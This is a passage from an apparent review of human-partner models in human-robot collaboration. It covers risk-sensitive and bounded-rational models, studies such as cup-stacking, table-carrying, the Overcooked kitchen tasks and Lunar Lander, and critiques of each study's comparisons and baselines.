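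A long following distance may be a preference, though. Both models assumed that drivers dislike any gap longer than 2.5 metres, which is roughly the point of collision in the simulator, so neither could represent someone who finds six car lengths comfortable. Only the risk-sensitive model could imitate this preference, by inflating the probability of braking. Singh and colleagues argue that changing the cost weights alone is not enough, since the noisy-rational model had its own fitted weights and still predicted worse. But those weights applied only to the features on their list, which did not include a preferred gap.

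The researchers also fitted both models separately to each driver, without comparing them with a risk-sensitive model fitted to all ten drivers together, so the study does not show the value of learning about individuals. The shared model might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the differences between participants 2, 4 and 5 suggest that it would not have achieved all of it. The leading car ignored the participants, so none of them worked with a partner that used the predictions.

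### Learning during the task

Smith and Zhang's Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind applies this idea to an agent that acts on what it learns about its partner. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe and want. Here it means considering several possible attitudes to risk and adapting to the one the partner seems to have.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, include a short paper in which Smith and Zhang explain how they compute behaviour for each attitude. They start with a range of CPT parameters and need no data from people. For each set of parameters, a program plays many simulated games and learns a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. It lists the situations that could come next, treats them as the outcomes of a gamble, and moves Q a little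 towards the gamble's CPT value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[CPT(r + κV(s′)) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next situation. The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment, and the discount factor κ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an action has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a situation worth 105 points and otherwise leads to one worth nothing. If there is no immediate reward and no discounting, ordinary learning moves Q towards 21. With the 1992 parameters, the CPT version moves it towards 15.7. If Q is now 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, one update raises it to 11.1 with ordinary learning and to 10.6 with the CPT version.

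The distorted values feed into later updates, so the simulated person distorts risks at every step. In Kwon and colleagues' maze model, people distort only the risk immediately in front of them. Smith and Zhang also add random error and limited reasoning depth to their model.

With a new partner, the agent has to infer which attitude to risk the partner has. The standard method is Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies its current probability for each attitude by the probability that someone with that attitude would have acted as the partner just did, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

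Suppose that, given a choice of two towers, a cautious partner builds the stable one 84 per cent of the time and a bold partner 15 per cent of the time, and that the robot starts by assigning the two types equal probability. After the partner builds one stable tower, the probability that they are cautious is 0.84/(0.84 + 0.15), or 85 per cent. After two, it is 97 per cent. If the partner then builds the unstable tower, the probability drops to 86 per cent.

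The robot can choose its action by averaging over the possible attitudes, weighted by their probabilities. Before the first tower, it puts the probability of the stable one at 49.5 per cent. After it sees one stable tower, this rises to 74 per cent. With the clash delays assumed earlier, the arm should avoid the closer cup once this probability passes 60 per cent, so one observation would be enough to change its move.

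The robot learns much more slowly when the types are harder to tell apart. If cautious partners built the stable tower 60 per cent of the time and bold ones 40 per cent, the robot would need to see eight stable towers in a row to be at least 95 per cent sure that its partner was cautious. However many choices it saw between these two towers, it could not tell whether a partner was distorting the rewards or the probabilities.

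Inference gets harder when the robot must learn more than risk attitudes. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) aims to recover people's rewards, reasoning depth and risk parameters together from how two people leave a room without colliding. Because a preference and a distortion can produce the same behaviour, each additional unknown gives the robot more ways to explain what it sees.

Smith and Zhang tested their adaptive agent only with simulated partners, which had the kind of risk-sensitive biases the agent was designed to recognise. Teams with this agent performed better and coordinated more smoothly than teams with an agent that assumed a rational partner. The adaptive agent also respected its partner's risk preferences more closely and behaved more predictably. Smith and Zhang take these results to suggest that the method will work with real people who have such biases, but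 the test does not show how often real partners resemble the simulated ones.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

Smith and Zhang's other 2025 study, *What if I'm wrong?*, did involve human participants. It examines what happens when the robot misjudges its partner. The analysis covers 38 people, who each played seven games in which they and the robot pursued a target together and had to decide whether to take risks.

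Smith and Zhang trained two robot policies in advance, one for a range of risk-averse partners and the other for a range of risk-seeking ones. They then matched or mismatched the policies with participants:

| | Robot assumes a risk-averse partner | Robot assumes a risk-seeking partner |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse person | Correct | Wrong |
| Risk-seeking person | Wrong | Correct |

The robot did not learn the person's attitude to risk during the games. The study therefore tests the effect of right and wrong assumptions about that attitude, not whether a robot can learn it.

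When the robot assumed the wrong attitude to risk, teams earned significantly less reward and completed fewer tasks. Games lasted longer, and the human player became harder to predict. Teams with a risk-averse person took more risks and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer, so the robot's behaviour pulled the team away from what its partner wanted. Simulations showed the same losses in reward and completed tasks.

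Participants also rated the robot as less trustworthy on average when its assumption was wrong, and their trust declined over time. These ratings are the most direct evidence about trust. Smith and Zhang also treat longer games and lower predictability as signs of damaged trust, on the theory that people judge a machine partly by how suitable its way of working seems. Game length and predictability show that the teamwork suffered, but they do not record what people felt.

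Smith and Zhang's results are harder to interpret because of how they created the two groups. They told some participants that there was a high chance of a large penalty and others that there was a low chance of a small one, rather than measuring participants' existing attitudes to risk. They also excluded eight participants who did not follow the manipulation well.

Someone with no bias would also respond to such information. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 points. A person who believes it carries a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 points should avoid it, because the average loss is 5, while a person who believes it carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 2 points should take it, because the average loss is 0.1. A noisy-rational model predicts both choices if it uses each person's beliefs about the probabilities and penalties. The study may therefore show that a robot does badly when it misunderstands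 what its partner has heard about the game, which could happen without any difference in attitude to risk.

The study compares a correct risk model with an incorrect one. Neither robot used a noisy-rational, risk-neutral or perfectly rational model of its partner, so the study cannot show whether guessing a partner's attitude to risk is better than not guessing. If games were eight seconds shorter with a correct guess than with a wrong one, game length with no guess could fall anywhere between the two. If a correct guess shortens games by six seconds compared with no guess and a wrong one lengthens them by two, guessing shortens games on average as long as the robot is right more than a quarter of the time. If those two figures are swapped, the robot has to be right more than three-quarters of the time.

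Smith and Zhang cite only thin evidence from earlier work that a correct model brings benefits. They cite Kwon and colleagues for greater trust, but the only clearly significant rating in the cup-stacking study was of the robot's efficiency. For better coordination, they cite *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021), a theoretical study with no participants. In its model, a bias towards optimism and the ability to plan ahead make self-interested individuals cooperate more. This result concerns the effect of having the bias and does not show that a robot gains by recognising it in people.

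They plan to develop robots that account for uncertainty about the partner when choosing actions, rather than simply trusting their estimates, and robots that try to repair trust after a mistake by explaining what they had assumed. The first idea fits the Bayesian calculation above. A robot that is 55 per cent sure its partner is cautious should act differently from one that is 97 per cent sure. The less certain robot should often wait or choose an action that works reasonably well with both types of partner, if it can.

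### Should the robot go along with the partner's attitude?

Once a robot has learned its partner's attitude to risk, it can accommodate that attitude or try to correct it. Smith and Zhang count it as a success when the team follows the partner's risk preferences. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) instead aims to correct for them. In a multi-armed bandit, a person repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In the assistive version, a robot, such as a household helper, teams up with that person. The robot has a prospect-theory model of a risk-averse person and observes the rewards, so that it can remove the effect of the person's bias and choose more rationally.

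With the two towers, this robot would steer a cautious person towards the unstable tower and earn the team one more point on average. That would help someone who had misjudged the odds, but it would override the preference of someone who dislikes seeing a tower collapse. Unlike a robot designed only to stay out of the person's way, this robot therefore needs to determine why the person is cautious.

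The paper's algorithm increases the team's utility. Its brief evaluation examines whether the algorithm can handle arbitrary reward functions, so it does not compare a prospect-theory partner model with a noisy-rational one, and it provides little evidence of how people would react to such help.

### Different settings

A robot can reuse what it has learned about a partner's attitude to risk only if that attitude stays much the same from task to task. The maze study suggests it may not, since at least ten of the 17 players took the gamble with an unlikely gain but avoided the one with an unlikely loss. If a robot had seen one of these players take the first gamble and labelled them risk-seeking, it would have predicted the wrong choice at the other fork. CPT parameters could be more reliable than a label because a single set can predict both choices.

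But even the parameters may not transfer. People may be cautious on the road, as most drivers in the yellow-light survey were, and ignore a similar danger elsewhere. UC San Diego's *How risk averse are humans when interacting with robots* describes a study in which participants chose a path through a crowded virtual grocery store where some shoppers had COVID. They earned a reward for reaching their goal quickly, and focused on that certain reward without weighing the risk of infection. Participants couldn't catch a disease in a virtual store, so people might take more care in a real one. The researchers hope to follow up with an in-person study and a more diverse group.

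A person's attitude to risk may also depend on whether they are competing or collaborating with the robot. Someone may take a chance to get ahead of a robot opponent, but avoid the same chance when failure would also hurt a robot teammate. *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams* (Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio, 2026) addresses this contrast. If people's willingness to take risks does change between the two, a robot that learned a person's attitude while playing against them would have to relearn it before working with them.

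## Does it help to model a partner who plans, sees or remembers only so much?

People also make predictable mistakes when no gamble is involved. They may plan only their next move, miss what a robot did while they weren't looking, or misjudge how a machine responds to its controls. A robot that models the cause of a mistake can sometimes prevent it. For example, if its partner hasn't noticed that a plate is clean, the robot can carry the plate past them so they see it.

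### Taking a mug the comfortable way

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the example of a person who takes a mug from a robot and has to put it on a shelf. The most comfortable grip at the handover may force the person to twist their arm at the shelf, or to change grip. A perfect planner would consider both moments, but the myopic model assumes the person considers only the handover.

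Let r be the way the robot holds the mug, h the person's grip, C₁ the person's discomfort at the handover and C₂ their discomfort at the shelf. For a single handover, Dragan's two optimisation steps become:

h*(r) = the grip h that minimises C₁(r, h)

r* = the hold r that minimises C₁(r, h*(r)) + C₂(h*(r))

The first line predicts the person's short-sighted response to each hold. The second chooses the hold for which that response works out best overall. These invented figures show the effect:

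| Robot's hold | Person's grip | Discomfort at the handover | Discomfort at the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Side | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| A | Top | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | Side | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| B | Top | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A robot that expects its partner to plan ahead chooses hold A, because the best total there is 5. But a myopic person takes the mug by the side and ends up with a total of 10. With hold B, the top grip is more comfortable at the handover, so the same person takes it and ends up with 6.

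Noise cannot replace myopia in this example. A noisy-rational model that scores each grip by its total discomfort rates hold A as better at every θ from zero upwards. But if the person is myopic and also noisy (θ = 1), hold B is better, with an average discomfort of 8.2 compared with 9.4 for hold A. The two models differ only in what they count as reward, so an experiment could easily compare them.

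Dragan's summary of the handover study reports no such comparison and gives no number of participants. People took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal location, and the robot successfully steered them towards grips that suited the goal. This shows that a robot can influence a person's grip by changing which grips are comfortable, but not how much of the benefit depends on assuming that the person is myopic.

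A person who takes the comfortable grip may also have different preferences than the robot assumes. They may not mind twisting their arm, or may find it easy to change grip. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier handover work relied on a discomfort formula that merely seemed reasonable. In this paper, the robot learns the formula from each person's choices.

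The follow-up describes an arm posture by its joint angles qᵢ and gives it the discomfort

C = Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − qᵢ*)²,

where qᵢ* is the most comfortable angle for joint i and wᵢ is how much the person minds moving that joint away from it. The probability of a posture is proportional to exp(−C), which is the noisy-rational formula with discomfort as a negative reward. The robot starts with many guesses about the angles and weights. After each handover, it updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule.

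Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person minds bending the wrist three times as much as the elbow (weights of 3 and 1) or the reverse. It offers an object with two handles. One requires a bend of one radian (57 degrees) at the wrist, and the other the same bend at the elbow. If the person chooses the elbow, the probability of the first guess rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If both handles required a bend of only 0.3 radians, the same choice would raise it to just 54 per cent.

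The robot therefore learns less from comfortable handovers. Bestick and colleagues tested this trade-off with five people. A robot that sought information always offered bicycle handlebars, which have two widely separated grips, while a robot that put comfort first always offered a bicycle lock. The information-seeking robot was initially better at predicting later grips, but its advantage disappeared after about two training handovers. Four of the five participants preferred the robot that put comfort first.

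A robot that can easily change its plan may not need to model myopia. Dragan also describes an online study in which 234 people solved routing puzzles with a robot avatar. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recalculated this plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept to its original plan. So even the unrealistic assumption of a perfect partner was useful when the robot kept correcting for the resulting errors. In a handover, however, the robot has to choose its hold before the person chooses a grip, so it cannot correct a bad prediction in time.

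### When to insist and when to give way

A robot may know a better way to do a task than its human partner. If the robot always follows the person, the team never uses it, but if the robot never yields, it may lose the person's trust. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) addresses this problem with the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, which describes how a person changes strategy in response to a robot.

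*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains the model with a person and a robot carrying a table together. They can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise, and each of these strategies is a "mode". When their modes differ, the person may switch to the robot's mode at the next step, with a probability that depends on the person's adaptability, α. The person works out the robot's mode only from its last k moves, because a fast task leaves little time to think.

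The robot doesn't know α, but it can learn about it by disagreeing with the person and seeing whether they give way. Suppose that half of all people give way 80 per cent of the time and the other half give way 10 per cent of the time. Turning the table in the better direction saves ten seconds, and each disagreement loses three. On the first attempt, there is a 45 per cent chance that the person will give way, so insisting saves 4.5 seconds on average, more than the three lost. If the person refuses, the chance that they are the adaptable type falls from 50 to 18 per cent, and the chance that they will give way next time falls to 23 per cent. Insisting again would save only 2.3 seconds on average, less than the three lost, so a robot that looks one step ahead should now turn the table the person's way.

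According to Nikolaidis and colleagues, teams were more effective with this approach than with a robot that only adapted to the person, and people continued to trust the robot. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review, lists 69 participants for the 2016 version of the table-carrying study. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results for social navigation and for shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot jointly control one machine. Performance improved because many people adopted the robot's strategy, and trust ratings were comparable to those for a robot that only followed the person.

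These comparisons don't isolate the effect of modeling limited memory. The robot that only adapted never tried to lead, so the improvement may come from trying to lead, and any reasonable rule for when to stop might have worked. To test the memory assumption, researchers would have to compare the limited-memory model with a model of a person who remembers every move. A noisy-rational baseline would also need some way to represent people who change their minds.

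The experiments also made it unusually safe for the robot to lead. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm that cleared two bottles from a table. The researchers asked each participant which bottle the robot should take first, then made the other bottle the better choice, so every participant started with the wrong plan and the robot was always right. Participants in the two conditions with an adaptive robot also heard in advance that it had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, which may have made them more willing to give way. A robot that sometimes insisted on the worse option would probably save less time and lose more trust.

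A robot that leads also has to predict how much its partner will learn from its actions. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compares two assumptions in a table-clearing task. Under complete adaptation, a person who sees the result of one action may learn the value of all the robot's options. Under partial adaptation, they can learn only about the action they saw. For instance, a person who watches the robot lift a heavy bottle learns that it can do this, but not whether it will drop a glass. The partial model led to better team performance. Both models are structured, so this result does not show that either is better than a noisy-rationality model.

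### A partner who is facing the other way

Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, designed a robot for a partner who can see only part of the room. In their simulated kitchen, a person and a robot grill steaks, chop onions and wash plates. A person who stands at the chopping board for a long time may not know what the robot has done, and may set off to do a job it has already finished.

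The robot keeps one record of the kitchen as it is and another of what the person should know about it. It updates an object in the second record only after the object has been within the person's 120-degree field of view for three time steps. When the object leaves the field of view, the second record keeps the object's last known state. If the robot takes a clean plate from the sink behind the person's back, the second record still shows the plate in the sink, and the robot can predict that the person may go there to fetch it.

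The robot can't be sure which job the person will choose, so it assigns each job a probability and updates these probabilities from the person's position and direction of movement. For each move it could make, it simulates several short continuations, some of which bring the robot into the person's view. It then chooses the move with the best expected result, counting a penalty for every step and a reward for every completed part of the meal.

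Suppose the robot can show the person the plate by making a detour that adds two steps, and a person who hasn't seen it will waste eight steps on a trip to the sink. The detour is worthwhile if the probability of that trip is above 25 per cent. A robot that assumes its partner sees everything puts this probability at zero, so it never makes the detour. With noise added to that model, the robot would allow for a wasted trip, but it would not predict that showing the person the plate would prevent it.

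In simulations of six kitchens, the robot that modelled its partner's field of view needed 152 actions per task on average, compared with 165 for one that assumed full vision. The simulated partners had exactly the limits that the first robot assumed, so some advantage was likely.

In the user study, 27 participants worked with both robots in two kitchens. They chose the jobs, and the program moved their character along the shortest route. They could interrupt a job if it turned out to be pointless. Hsu and colleagues counted the interruptions and measured the knowledge gap, the number of differences between the actual kitchen and the person's record of it.

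| Kitchen | Knowledge gap with the field-of-view robot | Interruptions with the field-of-view robot |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on three sides | Smaller (p = .015) | Fewer (p = .012) |
| Central island | No significant difference (p = .823) | No significant difference (p = .636) |

In the first kitchen, both differences are about half a standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the robot made no difference in the second kitchen because people who delivered a dish to the island could see everything anyway. One would expect this if the benefit comes from correcting for limited vision. The difference between the kitchens was significant for both measures, but only narrowly (p = .043 and p = .039).

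The interruptions are stronger evidence than the knowledge gap because they show what participants did. The gap depends on the researchers' rules for what people know. The field-of-view robot plans with the same kind of rules, so a smaller gap partly shows that the robot worked as designed.

The researchers also imposed the visual limit themselves, by blacking out the screen outside the character's field of view. The study therefore shows that a robot can benefit from modelling a limit that its designers know exactly. In a real kitchen, people turn their heads, hear the tap running and guess what a partner has been doing. Hsu and colleagues built a virtual-reality version with a more natural view, but it was only a demonstration, because expert users controlled the human character according to set rules.

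Both robots assumed that people choose the next useful job without planning further and pick at random between equally useful ones, so the two models differed only in their assumption about vision. The article gives no completion times or rating scores from the user study, but it mentions that participants sometimes found the robot's actions confusing or suboptimal. A detour that lets a person see a plate may look like a mistake if the person doesn't know its purpose.

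### Misjudging the controls

A person can see everything and plan well, yet still fail because they misunderstand the machine. Suppose someone uses a joystick to move a robot arm to a target 10 centimetres away. They believe a full push moves the arm 10 centimetres, but it moves the arm 20. If the robot assumes that its user understands the controls, it will infer from a full push that the target is 20 centimetres away.

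*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models this user as noisily rational but mistaken about how the machine works. The user chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q′(a)), where Q′(a) is the long-term value the action would have if the machine worked as the user believes. The robot first estimates these beliefs from tasks whose goal it knows. It can then work out where the user expected an action to lead and replace the action with a command that leads there. In the joystick example, it would halve the push.

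Twelve people tested the method in Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They landed successfully more often with the correction than without it. The study did not test whether the correction helped more than assistance based on a noisy-rational model with accurate beliefs.

The correction may also need to change as people learn. If the joystick user learns that a full push moves the arm 20 centimetres, they will push only halfway for a target 10 centimetres away. A robot that still halves every push would then move the arm only 5 centimetres. A model of mistaken beliefs is probably most useful for beginners, or for machines whose behaviour people find hard to learn.

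### Doing the best one can

Sometimes a person's action looks poor only because the robot overestimates what they could have done. Someone who teaches a robot arm by guiding it may lack the strength or precision to show it the path they want. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) propose that the robot compare a demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives, which the person could probably have managed.

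The noisy-rational formula stays the same, and only the list of options in its denominator changes. Suppose that a person guides the arm past a vase at a distance of 10 centimetres, and the robot wants to know whether they care about the vase. If they do, each extra 10 centimetres is worth one point to them. If they don't, every path is equally good. With θ = 1 and both possibilities equally likely at the start, the robot reaches these conclusions:

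| Distances that the robot thinks the person could choose | Probability of this path if they care | Probability of this path if they don't | Robot's belief that they care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cm | 3% | 20% | 14% |
| 0 or 10 cm | 73% | 50% | 59% |
| 10 cm only | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With the full list, the robot decides that the person probably doesn't care, because someone who did would have kept further away. This conclusion is wrong if the person could not have moved the arm more than 10 centimetres from the vase. The second row gives the right answer. The third row lists too few options, so the robot learns nothing from the demonstration, but at least it doesn't become confident of something false.

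Jonnavittula and Losey prove more generally that underestimating a person's options gives better worst-case results than overestimating them. In their simulations and user study, robots using the method also inferred people's objectives better. This is the closest comparison with a noisy-rational model in this section, because the competing methods apply the same formula to a wider set of options. It also provides another reason, besides Luce's problem with near-copies, why a noisy-rational model can fail when the person has made no mistake.

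### Guessing how far ahead the other person reasons

When two partners act at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. Level-k models limit how many times a person repeats this reasoning. At the lowest level, the person ignores the robot. At the next level, they respond to a robot that expects to work with someone at the lowest level, and so on.

Suppose that a person and a robot push a cart together, and that the best total push would be 10 if pushing took no effort. Let h be the person's push and r the robot's. The team pays a cost of

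(10 − h − r)² + h² + r²,

which combines the shortfall with each partner's effort. A person who ignores the robot pushes with 5. The robot's best response is 2.5. A person who expects 2.5 from the robot pushes with 3.75, to which the robot should respond with about 3.13. At the next level, the person pushes with 3.44. The pushes approach 3.33 each, the point at which neither partner could do better by changing alone.

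*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) applies this idea to shared control, in which a person and a robot act on the same machine. Before the task, the program computes human strategies for five levels. During the task, the robot repeatedly predicts how the machine would move under each strategy and compares the predictions with the actual movement. It doesn't need to measure the person's force directly.

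Each strategy j has a running total of prediction errors, Eⱼ, and its probability is

P(j) = exp(−βEⱼ) / Σ exp(−βEᵢ),

where β controls how quickly errors count against a strategy. The formula looks like the noisy-rational one, but here it describes the robot's uncertainty about the person's strategy, not randomness in the person's choices.

In the cart example, suppose for simplicity that the robot can observe the person's push, which is 3.8. The first three human levels predicted pushes of 5, 3.75 and 3.44. With β = 1.2, the probabilities of these levels after one observation are 13, 52 and 35 per cent respectively. After five such pushes, the probability of the middle level is 87 per cent. As k rises, neighbouring levels become harder to distinguish because their predictions get closer together, but the choice between them also matters less for the robot.

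The robot uses all the probabilities to choose its next action. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared this rule with responding only to the most likely level and with averaging the stored robot responses for all the levels. They tested the rules on a mathematical control problem and a simulated two-joint arm.

All of these tests used a simulated human rather than real participants. The researchers generated its actions from the same five strategies that the robot had stored, so the robot never faced behaviour outside its model. Even then, the robot could be slow to become certain. In one test with the arm, the simulated human followed the third strategy 83 per cent of the time. After 60 seconds, the robot correctly rated that strategy the most likely but gave it a probability of only 36 per cent.

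In the control problem, the new rule reduced the robot's total cost by 40 per cent compared with responding to the most likely level, but the simulated person had to make 4 per cent more effort. Compared with averaging, it reduced the robot's total cost by 28 per cent, and the person had to make 8 per cent more effort. People who need a robot's assistance might not consider this an improvement. All three rules used the same level-k estimates, so the results do not show whether level-k reasoning predicts people better than noise does.

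The tests also kept every past error in the running total, although the method allows the robot to discount old ones. Without discounting, the robot would react slowly if a person's reasoning changed as they got used to it.

Dragan describes some human evidence for a simpler model of limited reasoning. In a driving simulator, an autonomous car modeled human drivers as taking its plan as given and choosing their own best response, without trying to influence the car in turn. This let it merge in front of someone who was likely to slow down. The car achieved a significantly higher reward than one that modeled people as moving obstacles. Since such obstacles don't react at all, the comparison shows that predicting reactions helps, but it doesn't test which depth of reasoning to model.

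### The comparisons side by side

Only the work on restricted options compares a structured model with noisy-rational choice. The other studies used a different baseline, or Dragan doesn't report one.

| Limit | Task and participants | Comparison | Noisy-rational baseline? | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only the next step | Taking an object from a robot and placing it | None in Dragan's account | No | Grips better suited to the goal |
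| Short memory and willingness to adapt | Carrying a table; 69 people in the 2016 version | A robot that only adapts to the person | No | Better team performance; trust maintained |
| Limited field of view | Simulated kitchen; 27 people | A partner who sees everything | No | Smaller knowledge gap and fewer interruptions in one of two kitchens; no rating scores |
| Mistaken beliefs about controls | Lunar Lander; 12 people | Playing without assistance | No | More successful landings |
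| Restricted options | Teaching a robot by demonstration; simulations and a user study | The same formula with a wider set of options | Yes | Better inference of people's objectives |
| Level-k reasoning | Two simulated control tasks; no people | Two other ways of using the same estimates | No | Lower robot cost, but more human effort in the task where the researchers measured it |
| Responding to the robot's plan as fixed | Driving simulator | A person treated as an obstacle | No | Higher reward for the autonomous car |

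## Can a model learned from human data replace a named bias?

A robot can predict a systematic deviation without a theory of its cause. If most recorded participants built the stable tower, a model fitted directly to the recordings will predict that tower for the next participant, whether people choose it because they distort probabilities, dislike collapses or find the arithmetic hard. But someone has to record people doing the task, and the model may fail when the task changes.

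### Cooking with a partner

Much of the research on such models uses Overcooked, a video game in which two players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for experiments. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

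The difficulty comes from the kitchen's layout. In Cramped Room, the players easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they share a circular corridor and collide if one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better if they pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for a different part of the job.

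At the time, developers often trained game-playing agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. An opponent who plays worse than those copies only makes a competitive game easier to win, but a partner who plays worse can hurt both players in a cooperative game. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a move worth 8 points if its partner plays the best reply, but only 1 point if the partner does not.

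Their alternative was to train the agent to score as many points as possible with an imitation of a human player as its partner. To build the imitation, they recorded pairs of people playing, with about 16 usable games per layout. They then used half of the recordings to train a neural network to predict which action a person would take in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. A second imitation, built from the other half, stood in for a person in simulated tests.

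Sixty online participants also played all five layouts, each with only one of the agents. The imitation-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the agent trained in a small population of other agents (p < .01).

These results exclude 41 games. Some were broken, and in others the participant mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. When Carroll and colleagues included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Excluding them makes sense for a test of teamwork, but people may well watch or obstruct a new household robot too.

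The researchers' observations suggest why imitation helped. In one layout, the imitation-trained agent used both pots, whereas the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent kept colliding with people until they moved out of its way, while the imitation-trained agent tended to follow the person's direction when carrying onions. The gains were smaller with people than in simulation, possibly because people learned to adapt to the self-play agent's behavior.

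The study does not prove that the agent needed human data. The imitation behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped only by preparing the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely because the population-trained agent had also played with several partners and did no better, but that population had only three members. They did not include an agent trained with a noisy-rational partner, which would have been a more direct test.

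### A probability for every habit

Laidlaw and Dragan, whose commuter keeps taking the longer route A, wanted predictions as good as those of imitation without recordings from the same kitchen. Their Boltzmann Policy Distribution applies the noisy-rational formula to policies. A policy is a complete rule for behaviour, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. The probability that a person follows policy π is

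P(π) ∝ exp(θJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Very costly policies are still unlikely. But under this model the person draws a policy once and keeps to it, so a mistake in that policy recurs whenever the same situation does.

The robot updates the probability of each policy with Bayes' rule as it watches. To predict the next action, it averages over the policies:

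P(a | actions so far) = Σ π(a) P(π | actions so far).

The paper uses an integral instead of the sum because there are infinitely many policies. To illustrate the calculation, consider a commuter with only two possible habits. The first is to take route A on 90 per cent of days and route B on the rest, and the second is the reverse. Suppose that route B is worth 2.5 points more per day, that J is the average daily reward and that θ = 1. The first habit then earns 2 points a day less than the second, so it starts with a probability of 12 per cent.

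| Days on which the robot has seen route A | Probability of the route A habit | Prediction of route A tomorrow | Ordinary noisy-rational prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 8% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 8% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 8% |

After one day, the model gives the worse route a probability above 50 per cent, which the ordinary noisy-rational model cannot do. It does this without any explanation of why the commuter prefers route A.

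Before that first day, though, the model still predicts that the better route is more likely, and it starts afresh with every new person. The cup-stacking arm has to choose its first cup before it has seen its partner build anything. With this model, it would prepare for the unstable tower, which most people do not build, and could improve only from the second tower onwards. The risk-aware model, or an imitation of earlier participants, could predict the first tower correctly. Laidlaw and Dragan also point out that their model, like the ordinary one, assumes people are close to optimal, so it may predict very poor players badly.

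A game such as Overcooked has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes in the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list turns the network into a different policy. The training favours policies that score well but differ from one another. A second network learns to distinguish these policies from ones drawn without regard to reward, and the first network is trained to make that difficult, which keeps the policies varied.

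Another parameter sets how consistent people are assumed to be before reward is considered. With the value the researchers used, two-thirds of policies for a choice between two actions pick the same action at least nine times in ten. Only a fifth would do so if every mixture of the two actions were equally likely. The more consistent setting predicted human players better.

The last step is to predict actions during a game. The researchers sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained another network to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far. The network learns which early actions go with which later ones. Training it requires the game's rules and rewards, but no human recordings.

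### Better predictions, but no human teammates

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs in three of the five layouts. The models predicted each action in these games of about three minutes from the actions before it. The noisy-rational model did no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had learned from other people's games in the same layout.

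The noisy-rational model scored poorly partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay". The game runs at almost seven steps a second, so players probably stayed still in many steps because they could not press the keys fast enough, not because they chose badly. When the researchers left these steps out, the noisy-rational model predicted better, though still less well than the other two. A noisy-rational model that allowed for human reaction time would have been a stronger baseline.

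Two other comparisons help explain the new model's advantage. In one, the researchers removed all information about reward, so the robot started with random policies and learned only from the person's actions. This version seemed accurate mostly because it kept predicting "stay", and it did poorly on the other actions. In the other, an untrained imitation network learned during the test game itself, and it generally did worse than the Boltzmann Policy Distribution. Good predictions from three minutes of play therefore seem to require information about both what the player wants and what that player has done.

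The researchers then trained agents to cook with partners drawn from each model. They tested these agents with a behaviour-cloned stand-in for a person, so the study does not show whether people would benefit. Agents trained on the Boltzmann Policy Distribution did better than agents trained on the noisy-rational model in all three layouts, and came close to an agent trained with an imitation partner. The test probably favoured the imitation-trained agent, because the same method produced both its practice partner and the test partner.

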